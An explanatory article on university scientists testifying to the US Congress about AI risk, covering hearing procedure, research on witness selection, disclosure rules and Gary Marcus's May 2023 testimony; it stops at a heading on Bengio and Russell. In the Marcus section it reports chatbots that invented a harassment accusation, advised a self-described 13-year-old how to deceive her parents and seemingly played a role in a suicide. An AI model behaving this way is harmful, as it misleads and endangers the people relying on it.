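# University scientists testifying to the US Congress on AI risk

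## How Congress hears experts on AI

Since 2023, computer scientists, law professors and other university researchers have testified to the United States Congress about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and what lawmakers might do about them. Some have focused on the present harms of AI systems, such as discrimination, fraud and harm to children. Others have warned of catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or worse. They say this could happen if people misuse AI or lose control of it, meaning they can no longer correct, stop or direct it.

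A university witness is someone Congress invites mainly because they hold a university post, including an emeritus one. Many testify alongside industry witnesses, who represent a company that builds or sells AI, or its trade association. The distinction is not always clear, because a professor may also have a position or shares in a company.

Congress has two chambers, the Senate and the House of Representatives, and in both, committees do most of the detailed work on legislation. A chair from the majority party runs each committee, and a "ranking member" leads the minority side. When a committee wants outside advice on the record, it holds a hearing, a formal session with invited witnesses.

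### A hearing from start to finish

The chair decides whether to hold a hearing and on what subject. Staff help the chair decide by writing a memorandum on the need for the hearing, its scope, possible witnesses, the expected outcome and political considerations, according to the preparation checklist in *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a series of short guides by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. Members normally get at least a week's notice.

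Witnesses can testify only by invitation. Committee staff look for candidates and often interview them, and then the chair sends a formal letter. In the Senate, the two parties usually settle the list informally, according to the Congressional Research Service's guide to arranging witnesses, *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). If most of the minority's members on the committee ask, they may call their own witnesses on at least one day of the hearing, though they rarely invoke this right. The House has the same rule. The House majority must invite the minority's picks, but it may add more witnesses of its own, and the chair still controls the day and the seating of the panels, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings*. Committees generally look for a range of views, but they may invite only one side, so the balance of opinion among witnesses is weak evidence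 of the balance among scientists.

Witnesses then file written testimony, the full statement for the record. The Senate deadline is at least one day before the hearing, and many committees ask for it one to three days ahead. Committees seldom limit its length, so witnesses can include evidence, references and qualifications that will not fit into a short speech.

A Senate hearing on 25 July 2023 shows how much longer written testimony can be than spoken testimony. The Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law heard Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who also headed the Mila research institute; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In the printed record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Bengio's spoken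 statement fills less than two pages and his written one about 14. Russell's written statement fills about 21. Senators do use the written statements. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, began his questions with a story about the physicist Ernest Rutherford that Russell had included in his written testimony but had not told aloud.

House witnesses who do not represent a government must attach a disclosure to their statement, listing federal grants, federal contracts and payments from foreign governments from the previous 36 months that relate to the subject of the hearing. They must also say whether they are a director, officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in the subject (Congressional Research Service, *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings*, 2025). They do not have to disclose shares in an AI company if they hold no such role.

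Most Senate committees rarely swear in witnesses at hearings on legislation and keep the oath for investigations and confirmations; in the House, the chair decides. Blumenthal swore in all three witnesses in July 2023, citing his committee's custom. Lying can be a crime even without an oath. The House Committee on Oversight and Reform (2021) warned witnesses on a disclosure form that knowingly giving the committee material false information is a crime under a general federal statute. Both the oath and the statute bear mostly on matters of fact, such as a witness's funding or the result of an experiment, since a forecast about AI ten years ahead can turn out badly wrong without anyone having lied.

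Each witness usually speaks for about five minutes, then members ask questions in timed rounds. House members get five minutes each per witness under the standard rule. The Senate has no chamber-wide limit, so its committees set their own. In July 2023, Senator Blumenthal announced rounds of seven minutes. Committees commonly alternate between the parties, calling on members by seniority or order of arrival. Staff often draft the questions beforehand and put them in a briefing book with summaries of the testimony.

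This format gives members a good deal of control over what a witness talks about. Russell had just told the subcommittee that most of his work over the previous decade concerned the control of AI, but the first question he got was about threats to the 2024 election. Josh Hawley, the ranking member, began his own time by asking Amodei how large a stake Google held in Anthropic. A scientist's written statement is a better record of what they came to say than the exchange that follows, which reflects what the senators cared about.

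Attendance is often low. The record lists five of the subcommittee's eleven senators as present that afternoon. Most Senate committees need only one member present to take testimony, and House committees need at least two.

After the hearing, members may send witnesses questions for the record, which are answered in writing. These let a senator who missed the session take part, and they give a witness time to check a figure or work out a proposal in detail. Committees can print the answers with the transcript, but a published volume may not include any. The contents list of the July 2023 volume shows the three prepared statements and a newspaper article that Hawley submitted, but no written answers.

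Senate committees must put a transcript or recording of an open session online within 21 business days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). The printed volume comes later. For the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing *Oversight of A.I.* (2023), it came out in 2024. The hearing's web page also offers the three written statements for download.

### Briefings, roundtables, forums and task forces

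Experts also reach members of Congress by less formal routes, which leave much less of a record than hearings do. A hearing is public unless the committee votes to close it, which it can do only for specific reasons. In the House, these include endangering national security and exposing sensitive law-enforcement information. The Congressional Research Service (2007) described the vast majority of Senate hearings as open. A Senate committee that closes a hearing must still keep a transcript or recording unless a majority of its members vote otherwise.

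A briefing is an informal session in which experts inform members without the duties of formal testimony. There is ordinarily no oath or published transcript, and the organiser decides whether the public or the press may attend. Many briefings are closed, so members can ask elementary questions off camera and experts can admit doubt without giving an opponent a clip to use. But everyone outside the room must rely on what the participants choose to repeat.

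Committees sometimes hold a roundtable in place of the usual panel so that experts and members can talk with fewer time limits. Experts normally don't take an oath. A committee may hold a roundtable in public and record it, but a single member may also use the term for a private meeting. Readers therefore can't assume from the name that a meeting was open to the public or has a transcript.

In autumn 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, convened the best-known closed forums on AI, a series of nine meetings called the AI Insight Forums. They were not committee hearings, and guests did not testify under oath. The public could not watch, and no public transcript of the discussion exists.

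A task force is a group of members of Congress with a temporary assignment, such as the one that studied AI for the House in 2024. It can meet experts in a formal hearing or in private, and whether they take an oath or their words are transcribed depends on that choice. Its main publication is normally a report, in which the members summarise the experts' advice in their own words. The task force can recommend legislation, but a standing committee still has to take up the bill.

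News coverage does not always distinguish hearings from private briefings. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont arranged a session on the dangers of AI for 16 September 2026, and some outlets called it a hearing. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, described it as a private, bipartisan, one-hour briefing for senators. The announced speakers were the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the independent researcher Ajeya Cotra, with nobody from the large AI companies on the programme. Anyone can look up the written statements and senators' questions from a Senate hearing, but a newspaper's quotation may be the only public record of a private briefing. Readers can also easily mistake a remark made to reporters after a briefing for testimony.

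### From a bill to a law

A hearing does not itself change the law. A member must introduce a bill, which then goes to a committee, and most bills get no further. If the chair takes a bill up, the committee amends it in a meeting called a markup and votes on whether to report it (send it to the full chamber). Both chambers must pass identical text, and the president must sign it, unless two-thirds of each chamber override a veto. Between 3 January and 31 August 2026 members introduced 5,069 bills, committees reported 483, and 34 public bills became law, according to the Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026). That is roughly one law for every 149 bills introduced, though the ratio is crude because a bill can become law in the year after its introduction. A Congress lasts two years and finishes much of its business late. The previous Congress had enacted 42 of 11,877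 bills, or 0.4 per cent, by 26 March 2024, according to figures PolitiFact reported, and 274 by its end, according to the National Archives' *118th Congress*. The present Congress has still been slow. In March 2026 it was on pace for about 130 laws, according to TribLive, which would be the fewest in at least half a century. Bills that have not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Members also often add the text of a small bill to a large one that has to pass, and these counts miss small bills enacted that way. Even so, so few bills pass that the failure of any one AI bill is weak evidence about the quality of the advice behind it.

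University researchers have used several of these routes since 2023.

| Date | Body and setting | University witnesses | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee, hearing | Gary Marcus (New York University, emeritus) | Unreliable AI systems and a safety agency |
| 25 July 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee, hearing | Yoshua Bengio (Université de Montréal; also head of Mila), Stuart Russell (University of California, Berkeley) | Principles for regulating AI |
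| Autumn 2023 | Senate AI Insight Forums, nine closed meetings | Various university researchers among the guests | AI policy |
| 2024 | House task force on AI | Various university experts | AI policy |
| 16 September 2026 | Senators invited by Bernie Sanders, private briefing | Geoffrey Hinton (University of Toronto, emeritus) and Max Tegmark (Massachusetts Institute of Technology), as announced | Dangers of AI |

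## How university witnesses are chosen and how independent they are

Most congressional hearings have no professor on the panel. *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty*, a working paper by Dye on expert testimony, reports that researchers from major research universities appeared at 21 per cent of hearings between 1969 and 2021 and made up 18 per cent of the witnesses at those hearings. The Senate's AI hearing of July 2023 was unusual because two of its three witnesses were professors.

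Committees invite university scientists partly because they can explain how a technology works and answer questions in which a company witness has an obvious interest. At one hearing, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Senator Marsha Blackburn asked Russell whether the AI industry was mature enough to regulate itself. He said no, and agreed that Congress would therefore have to mandate a structure. Well-known scientists also add authority to a hearing, and Blumenthal introduced both professors with long lists of their achievements. Sometimes one witness suggests another. When Blackburn asked how songwriters could protect their work from AI, Russell said he was no expert on copyright and recommended a colleague, Pamela Samuelson, for a future hearing.

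Professors also have drawbacks because they tend to write for other specialists and their research takes years, while think tanks and government agencies write short papers for politicians. Two studies of witness lists help explain when committees call academics anyway.

### Who testifies, and when

*How Are Politicians Informed*, an article by the political scientists Ban, Park and You in the *American Political Science Review*, uses records of 74,082 committee hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. They took the witnesses' names and affiliations from ProQuest Congressional, a commercial database, and sorted the witnesses into 18 types. To do this, they matched each affiliation against lists of lobbying clients, political donors' employers, federal agencies and other organisations, then cleaned up the matches by hand. About 3 per cent of witnesses had no affiliation on record.

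Officials from federal agencies were the largest group, at 25 per cent of witnesses. Corporations supplied 8.9 per cent and trade associations 6.5 per cent. Universities and think tanks, which Ban and colleagues counted as a single "research" type, supplied 8.5 per cent, and their share grew gradually over the period. Combining them makes the figure less useful for studying professors, because many think tanks depend on donors who expect political results.

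Ban and colleagues also tried to measure what committees get from each type of witness. They counted how often witnesses in House hearings from 1997 to 2016 used any of 134 word stems that suggest analysis, such as those of "data", "estimate" and "percent". Officials and research witnesses used the highest proportion of these words, and ordinary citizens and religious groups the lowest. The gap was modest. In testimony of average length (1,923 words), an official would use about 32 more of them than a citizen. The measure is rough. It agreed fairly well with the judgement of two research assistants (a correlation of 0.6), but one of the highest-scoring statements was a witness's unfinished question about what a member meant by "higher costs".

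Their main argument is that committees seek analysis when their party interests allow it. They tested this on about 31,000 House hearings on legislation, excluding those they classed as oversight or investigation. The table shows each witness type's average share of a panel and the estimated change in that share, in percentage points, under two conditions. The estimates adjust for the committee, the subject and other factors.

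| Witness type | Average share (%) | Hearing considers a specific bill | President and House majority from different parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | 34.8 | −7.6 | −2.6 |
| Think tanks and universities | 9.3 | −1.9 | +2.2 |
| Corporations | 8.1 | −1.6 | no clear change |
| Membership associations | 7.8 | +3.1 | no clear change |
| Congress itself, including its support agencies | 7.7 | +6.2 | +1.0 |
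| Trade associations | 5.7 | +1.9 | no clear change |
| Labour unions | 2.2 | +0.6 | −0.4 |

Ban and colleagues attribute a bill's effect on witness selection to what the chair needs to know. A chair who has not yet put a bill forward has no position to defend and is free to learn. Once there is a bill, the chair wants to know who will support or oppose it, so calls more unions and associations. Under divided government, officials answer to a president from the other party, so the majority calls fewer of them and fills some of the gap with outside experts.

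Committees also need staff who can find the right scientist. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, which studied new technologies for committees and helped them sort through competing expert opinions, until a new Republican majority abolished it in 1995. Ban and colleagues compared the two House committees that had relied on it most, Energy and Commerce, and Science, with the other House committees before and after the closure. The share of research witnesses on the two committees' panels fell by 4.6 percentage points relative to other committees in 1995–96, from an average of 7.3 per cent before the change, and was still 3.7 points down in 1999–2000. It is hard to say how much of the fall came from closing the office, because the affected group had only two committees and there were staff cuts across the House at the same time.

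The AI hearing of July 2023 partly fits this pattern. It was not about a particular bill, and Blumenthal said its goal was to lay the ground for legislation. Companies are also somewhat more common at hearings without a bill, and one of the three witnesses ran a company. But the estimates come from the House, and this hearing was in the Senate. An effect of about two witnesses in every hundred is also too small to explain why two of the three witnesses were professors.

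### New subjects bring in more academics

Dye's explanation seems to suit AI better. Think tanks need donors who want visible influence, and agencies need politicians to protect their budgets, so both have reason to study subjects already on the political agenda. Universities reward researchers for original work that other specialists value, whether or not any politician has asked for it. When a new problem reaches Congress, academics are therefore more likely to know something about it already, and staff have few other experts to call. If the subject keeps coming back, think tanks and agencies catch up and offer material that is easier to use, and the professors' share falls.

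To test this, Dye needed a way to tell how new a subject was. The Policy Agendas Project, a research database, has short summaries of congressional hearings sorted into 20 policy topics. Dye compared each summary with earlier ones on the same topic, using three measures:

- The novel word count is the number of words in a summary that no earlier summary on the topic contains. "Blockchain" would have counted as one when Congress first discussed cryptocurrency.
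- Lexical recurrence is the average number of times the summary's words have come up before on that topic, on a logarithmic scale. A high score suggests an established subject.
- Semantic distance compares meanings. A language model turns each summary into a vector, a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. If *a* is the hearing's vector and *b* is the average vector for the same topic over the previous five Congresses, the distance is 1 − (*a*·*b*)/(|*a*||*b*|). It is 0 when the two point the same way and about 1 when they have nothing in common. The measure can recognise "global warming" and "climate change" as the same subject, which counting words cannot.

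The outcome is the share of a hearing's witnesses who were researchers at universities with very high research activity. Dye left out university presidents, deans and other administrators, who usually speak for their institutions. The statistical model's fixed effects give each committee, topic, chamber and two-year Congress its own baseline. Without these baselines, the Science Committee's habit of calling scientists, for example, could be mistaken for an effect of novelty. The full version of the model covers about 57,000 hearings and adjusts for the type of hearing, the chair's party and how much attention the topic was getting.

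The results for all three measures are in the direction Dye predicted. The academic share is about one percentage point higher for each additional novel word, and about six points higher for a fairly unfamiliar hearing (a semantic distance of 0.62) than for a fairly familiar one (0.30). It is about one point lower for each one-unit rise in lexical recurrence, meaning the words had come up about 2.7 times as often before.

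These figures seem to describe a favourable case, though, because Dye's graphs show predictions for House Science Committee hearings on science and technology, where professors are common. Across all hearings, academics make up only about 4 per cent of the average panel. By the same coefficients, one novel word would raise that share to about 4.2 per cent. The jump in semantic distance would raise it to about 5.6 per cent, which is a large proportional increase but adds few professors.

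Dye also checked whether committees call more experts of every kind when a subject is new, and they do not appear to. Think tanks, executive agencies and Congress's own analytical agencies each made up a smaller share of the panel when semantic distance was high. If that is right, the "research" type that Ban and colleagues used combines two groups whose shares move in opposite directions.

Dye's paper is still a draft, and some of its claims don't match its tables. Dye writes that the effect of semantic distance doubles from three points to six once the model includes the extra controls, yet the coefficient in the table gets smaller. Dye also describes the link between think tanks and recurring subjects as statistically significant, but the appendix table does not support this. The measures can also give misleading results. One of the ten hearings with the most novel words was about nominations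 to the Department of Agriculture, and its summary was full of nominees' names. The hearing with the highest lexical recurrence was about the US intervention in Grenada, even though the intervention had only just happened.

Dye's data end in 2021, before ChatGPT, and Dye compares academics with think tanks and agencies but not with companies. Companies do much of the leading AI research, so professors lack the advantage over them that they might have over a think tank. Dye's theory can explain why a committee would call Bengio or Russell rather than a policy analyst, but not why it would choose either of them over an engineer at Google.

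### Do members want information or support?

Both studies treat invitations largely as a way for committees to get information. A chair may instead want a respected person to say in public what the chair already thinks. Ban and colleagues accept that committees also use hearings to promote party agendas, and a leading question like the one Blackburn asked Russell is hard to read as a request for technical knowledge.

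Blumenthal's conduct in July 2023 fits either account. In his opening statement, before anyone had testified, he said he had concluded that the country needed some kind of regulatory agency. After the witnesses answered his question about elections, he said their points were a powerful argument for a single oversight body. He seems to have been collecting support for his view. But he had already read their written statements and held two earlier hearings, so experts may have helped him reach it. He also said that he and Hawley had introduced a bill on AI and Section 230, the law that shields online services from most liability for what users post, because of what witnesses told them at those hearings. If so, the two senators had learned from witnesses, though politicians also have an interest in crediting experts with their ideas.

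The two studies cannot settle the question because they record where witnesses work, not what they believe. Ban and colleagues considered measuring ideology from political donations, but many witnesses and their organisations have never made any. Their finding about bills also has another possible explanation, since a chair without a bill may be building the case for one. The same is true of Dye's result, because a chair looking for an ally on a new subject would also find that most of the candidates were professors. The evidence on the chair's party is mixed. Dye's main model shows no clear difference under Democratic chairs, while an alternative model that counts academic witnesses shows a rate about 18 per cent higher.

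Researchers could get better evidence by comparing the views witnesses had published before they were invited with a survey of the whole field. If committees want information, their witnesses should roughly reflect the range of expert opinion, regardless of the chair's views. If they want support, the chair's earlier statements should predict which experts get invited. A change of party control would be a good test, because the same committee would be choosing witnesses on the same subject under a new chair. Staff could also say whom they had considered and turned down. Closed meetings such as Schumer's forums would be another useful comparison, because members can learn from experts in private but gain little from an endorsement the public doesn't hear.

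Until someone does this work, it is safest to assume that both motives are present. A witness may still be right if a chair picked them because they agree with the chair, but the invitation is not evidence that they are right.

### Commercial ties and reputation

At the July 2023 hearing, Bengio gave two reasons for trusting academics. He said that many, though not all, have no commercial ties, and that they need to protect their reputations to continue their careers. He added that they were not perfect. He was answering Senator Amy Klobuchar's question about why social media companies should share data with researchers, but his reasons also apply to professors who testify before Congress.

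AI professors often start companies or work for them. Bengio co-founded Element AI, which the software firm ServiceNow later bought. Marcus founded Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016. Hinton worked part-time at Google for about a decade while keeping his link with the University of Toronto, and left Google in 2023. Describing any of the three only as a professor leaves out these ties, which were public knowledge. The ties don't show that their testimony was wrong, and Google is unlikely to have wanted Hinton's warnings.

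Funding can also come from people who want action on AI risk. Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley began in 2016 with a grant of about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much work on the dangers of advanced AI. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on the technology. A funder may choose researchers who already share its concerns, so a grant does not prove that money changed anyone's views. It can still affect which researchers have the staff and time to advise Congress, and a centre that depends on concern about a risk has some interest in that concern continuing.

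Companies also have influence over researchers because they control the data and systems researchers want to study. Russell told Klobuchar that he had taken part in a three-year negotiation for access to a large platform's data, and that the company had pulled out at the end. A researcher in that position may hesitate to criticise the company, or may resent it.

Bengio's point about reputation is strongest, and a professor's independence most valuable, when other researchers can test the testimony. A computer scientist who misdescribes an experiment risks correction by colleagues who can check it. It is much harder to hold someone to a forecast about AI in ten years, and other specialists may pay little attention to what a computer scientist tells senators about licensing law.

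Senators do not always question witnesses evenly about funding. In his first round of questions in July 2023, Hawley got Amodei to agree that Google had invested about $300 million in Anthropic for at least a tenth of the company. He asked neither professor about funding in that round.

### What witnesses have to disclose

The House disclosure rule would reveal only some of these ties, partly because of its origins. Representative John Doolittle, a California Republican, sponsored it in 1997 as "Truth in Testimony". According to the Philanthropy Roundtable's *Truth in Testimony*, the rule continued an earlier fight to limit lobbying by groups that received taxpayers' money. It therefore covered federal money but not money from companies. The House added foreign payments later.

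Witnesses also found a way round the disclosure rule. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, explained in *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table* that the rule covered money paid to the witness or to an organisation the witness represented, so someone who claimed to speak only for themselves could leave out their employer's funding. In *Rules package closes witness conflicts loophole* (2021), the news site Sludge gave the example of Michèle Flournoy, a former defence official who was also a director of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. In 2021 the House added the question about directorships and similar posts, which applies even to witnesses who testify in a personal capacity.

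A professor testifying to the House has to disclose a National Science Foundation grant for work on AI safety, but not a grant from a private foundation. They also don't have to disclose a gift from an AI company that funds their laboratory, unless they hold a post at the company. Bengio's institute, Mila, receives money from the Canadian government, so he would probably have had to declare that at a House hearing on AI. Witnesses fill in the disclosure forms themselves, and POGO noted that each committee is responsible for checking the forms it receives.

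The House rule does not bind Senate committees, and the printed volume of the July 2023 hearing lists no disclosure forms for any of the three witnesses. Readers would mostly have to look elsewhere to find out who had funded Bengio's and Russell's research.

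## Gary Marcus in May 2023: unreliable systems and a safety agency

The Senate Judiciary subcommittee's series of hearings on AI began on 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Marcus was the only university witness. The other two witnesses were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Nine of the subcommittee's eleven senators attended, as did four other members of the full committee, a much higher turnout than in July.

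Marcus is an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University. He founded two AI companies, Geometric Intelligence and Robust AI, and told the senators that he came as both a scientist and a founder. After Uber bought Geometric Intelligence, he led Uber's AI laboratories, according to Fox News' *Altman discusses his 'greatest fears' for AI at Senate hearing* (2023). ITPro Today described him as still chief executive of Robust AI at the time of the hearing, but the committee listed only his university title. Leach's study of the subcommittee's AI hearings, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), classified him under both academia and the technology industry.

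### Why he thought AI needed outside inspection

A language model learns from huge amounts of text which words tend to follow others, so it can write fluent sentences whether or not they are true. Marcus based his case on this unreliability. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he described a chatbot that had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. He thought such inventions would also make real evidence easier to deny. A lawyer had told him a few days earlier that defendants were starting to claim that plaintiffs' legitimate evidence was made up.

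He also gave examples of dangerous advice. An open-source language model seemed to have played a role in a person's decision to take their own life, and it had never referred them to human help. Another system, which its developer had made available to millions of children, advised a user who claimed to be 13 on how to deceive her parents about going away with a 31-year-old man. Marcus told Senator Mazie Hirono that filters miss such cases because they check whether a request resembles examples of harmful content that developers have collected. The system has no general understanding of harm, so it can fail on a request unlike any of the examples.

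These individual incidents were enough to show that the failures were real, but Marcus gave no figures for how often they happened. He qualified some of his evidence, saying only that the model "seems to have played a role" in the suicide and telling senators that a study he cited, on chatbots changing users' opinions, had not been peer reviewed.

Next, he argued that companies were releasing these systems to huge numbers of people before anyone outside could check them. His main example was Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that advised a New York Times journalist to get a divorce. Two earlier chatbots, Tay and Meta's Galactica, had come off the market after problems, and Marcus had expected Microsoft to withdraw Sydney too. When it didn't, he largely stopped writing about technical questions and turned to policy. He was also worried about Auto-GPT, which outside developers built within weeks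 of OpenAI letting ChatGPT connect to other software. Auto-GPT gave a language model access to the internet and source code, and nobody had to show beforehand that it was secure.

Marcus thought competition explained the hurry. OpenAI had begun with a promise to benefit humanity without needing to make a financial return. Seven years later, he said, it was largely beholden to Microsoft, and the two companies' contest with Google over search had pushed Google's parent company to rush out products and play down safety. Marcus was interpreting these events as an outsider. Altman told the same hearing that OpenAI had tested GPT-4, its latest model, for more than six months before releasing it.

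Finally, Marcus argued that outsiders had no way to settle such disagreements. OpenAI had not disclosed what text it trained GPT-4 on, so scientists could not properly measure the unreliability he criticised. Marcus said researchers needed to know what was in the training text, partly because it affects a model's biases and partly because a model may have memorised the answers to a test. If the test questions were in its training data, a high score is weak evidence of how it will handle new ones.

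### A drug-style review and an agency with recall powers

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to propose two or three specific rules. Marcus asked for a safety review of AI systems before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review of medicines. He also asked for a "nimble monitoring agency" that could recall products, and public money for research on safer kinds of AI.

He described the review in more detail in *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023), his written answers to senators' follow-up questions. A developer releasing a system on a small scale for research would do little more than register it. For a large release, the company would have to submit a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the benefits outweigh the risks. Outside experts would examine it and could demand more data or further safeguards. At the hearing, Marcus suggested 100 million users as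 the scale at which a review becomes essential. He said a company could first release a system to one million or ten million people, which might reveal problems before it reached everyone else.

Reviewing a chatbot would be harder than reviewing a drug. A drug trial usually tests one treatment for a particular condition, but people can ask a chatbot about almost anything. Examiners would have to choose which harms to test for and how many failures to accept, and Marcus did not propose a standard for either. The number of users is also a poor guide to some dangers. In 2026 Anthropic offered a preview of its Mythos model to roughly 50 companies. The US government considered it a national security risk because it was so good at finding ways to break into computer systems, and the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to 120 companies, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's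 AI doomer moment*. A rule that began at 100 million users would not have covered Mythos, so Marcus's scheme would also need a test based on what a system can do.

The monitoring agency would watch products before and after release. Marcus told Senator Dick Durbin that existing regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission could deal with some of the problems, but that the country probably needed a Cabinet-level organisation. He argued that there were too many risks, and that the technology was moving too fast, for agencies to manage separately without a central body with technical expertise. In his written answers he suggested starting from the FDA's organisation chart, with a commissioner at the top and directors for different kinds of AI or risks, such as cybercrime and market manipulation. He also said he was no expert on structuring agencies. Altman supported a new agency too, while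 Montgomery preferred to build on existing regulators.

Blumenthal, who had spent 20 years as attorney general of Connecticut, warned that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and scientists. An agency could recall a chatbot that runs on a company's own computers by ordering the company to switch it off, but it could not retrieve every copy of a model that people had already downloaded, such as the open-source one in Marcus's suicide example.

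Marcus said a vital first step was to give independent scientists access to AI systems before release. They would need access to the model, information about its training data and enough computing power to run their own tests. Some outsiders now get early access. The nonprofit research organisation METR can examine models at OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and the federal government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with those two companies and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tech Policy Press argued that the federal centre's evaluations were still not independent of industry influence, and that independent researchers should also study matters such as privacy, beyond the national security risks that concern the government. This is much more access than scientists had in May 2023, but it falls short of the legally required outside review that Marcus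 wanted.

Marcus's least developed proposals were for two international bodies. The first was a research centre for AI safety modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries fund together. It would develop tools that did not yet exist, such as reliable ways of detecting misinformation, and would need governments to share costs and computing power. The second was an agency to coordinate rules between countries. Marcus argued that companies might welcome one, because training a different model for every country's laws would be expensive. When Durbin asked how such a body could get authority over everyone involved, Marcus said this was probably above his pay grade. He told Senator Chris Coons that the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, should take part, but that he was not qualified to say which institutional model was right.

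His written answers went further on copyright and tracing harm. He wanted developers to use copyrighted work only with the owner's permission. Under his proposal, after perhaps three years, any system that could not identify and pay its sources would lose access to copyrighted material. He also wanted licences and watermarks (hidden marks in AI output) so that investigators could trace harmful material to the system that produced it.

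### Objections to the plan

Hawley doubted that an agency would work because, he said, agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate. He asked why Congress shouldn't simply let people sue AI companies. Marcus did not want to rule out lawsuits, but said they could take a decade or more and that existing law had gaps. It was unclear, for example, which laws would apply if someone used AI to produce billions of pieces of misinformation, when no single piece did much damage.

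Marcus shared some of Hawley's worry. When Senator Peter Welch asked him about the dangers of a new agency, he named regulatory capture, in which the rules look strict but change little and are so costly to follow that only big companies can survive. His lighter rules for small releases would partly address this. Later critics of government review have made similar points about cost. Lyons (2026) argued in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that mandatory vetting would probably add little security while harming innovation and competition.

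The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argued that an FDA for AI would probably punish companies that were out of political favour, and that the risk was especially high for a product people use to express themselves. Marcus's plan is vulnerable to this objection because the president can dismiss members of the Cabinet at will. Welch favoured an independent commission, which the president would normally have less control over. Outside scientific reviewers would help in either case if the agency had to publish their findings.

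### What would change if models made fewer mistakes

Marcus was mainly worried about AI that works badly. He told the subcommittee that artificial general intelligence, a system that could replace people in a large share of jobs, was perhaps 50 years away. He thought long-term risks deserved attention as machines gained more influence over the world, but said "I don't think that's where we are right now". If his remedies were useful only against the problems of unreliable systems, better models would make them unnecessary.

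Leach, citing research from 2024, wrote that models still sometimes got even simple questions wrong, but gave no rate. Even a low error rate can produce many errors. If 100 million people each asked a chatbot one question a day and it got one answer in a thousand wrong, it would give 100,000 wrong answers a day. Altman told the hearing he feared that people would check answers less as systems improved. A reviewer would therefore need to know how often errors happened, how serious they were, and who was relying on the answers.

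Several of the dangers Marcus described do not depend on models making mistakes. Someone who wants to sway an election or run a scam would prefer a model that follows instructions reliably, and greater reliability would make Auto-GPT more useful to a criminal. A company's choice of training data could influence users' opinions even if every answer were accurate. If errors fell sharply, there would still be good reason for monitoring, scientists' access and review before release, though examiners would have to spend more of their review time on deliberate misuse.

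His request for research money depends more on his view of the technology. He wanted the government to fund AI that could reason about human values because he considered language models a poor basis for such reasoning. He had argued for this line of research long before the hearing. Other researchers could reasonably disagree, and if language models became trustworthy by other means, there would be less reason to fund an alternative.

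The government's response to Mythos supports the view that pre-release review can be justified even without Marcus's original argument that AI systems are unreliable. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's order on safety testing on the first day of his second term. Platformer attributed his administration's renewed interest in testing to Mythos, which worried officials because it worked so well. The framework that followed was weaker than the review Marcus wanted. By August 2026 the White House had finished it and could discuss it with AI companies, but it was voluntary, according to Gioino (2026) in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*.

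### How Marcus came to judge the hearing

Marcus left the hearing hopeful. According to ITPro Today, he said in a television interview the next day that he had seen "a lot of seriousness" from the senators and that they were moving much sooner than they had on social media.

In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* (2025), Marcus wrote that testifying had felt like the highlight of his life, but that almost nothing discussed at the hearing had come about. There was no national AI agency and no working system of international governance. Congress had, in his view, passed no meaningful AI regulation and was now trying to stop the states from passing their own. He also thought that AI-related hiring discrimination had probably grown and that scams had increased sharply, though he gave no figures for either.

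He also changed his mind about Altman. At the hearing, he had told senators that Altman's sincerity was obvious to anyone sitting next to him. Two years later, he wrote that he had believed Altman's support for regulation but probably shouldn't have, since Altman was now resisting regulation.

Marcus's main proposal is still the AI safety agency he asked for in 2023. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to pause AI development and ban systems that match or exceed human abilities. Marcus opposed it in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) because he thought a permanent ban by one country went too far, but he repeated that the United States needed the agency. He has become more open to a pause. In 2023 he signed a public letter calling for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but he told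 Senator Cory Booker that a pause was unrealistic and that he had signed to draw attention to the problem. By 2026 he thought a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for several years.

Marcus returned to his argument with Hawley in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026). He agreed with the senator that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, but objected to people who used liability as an argument against regulation.

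When technology executives met Trump at the end of that month, Marcus said self-regulation was not enough (PBS News, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026). Days later he predicted that AI would lead to deaths and called the White House's safety frameworks insufficient (Moriarty, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, 2026). His low opinion of Congress is not unusual. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (KSAT, 2026), a news report on local efforts to regulate AI, also described Congress as inactive on the subject.

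## Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in July 2023: losing control of advanced AI

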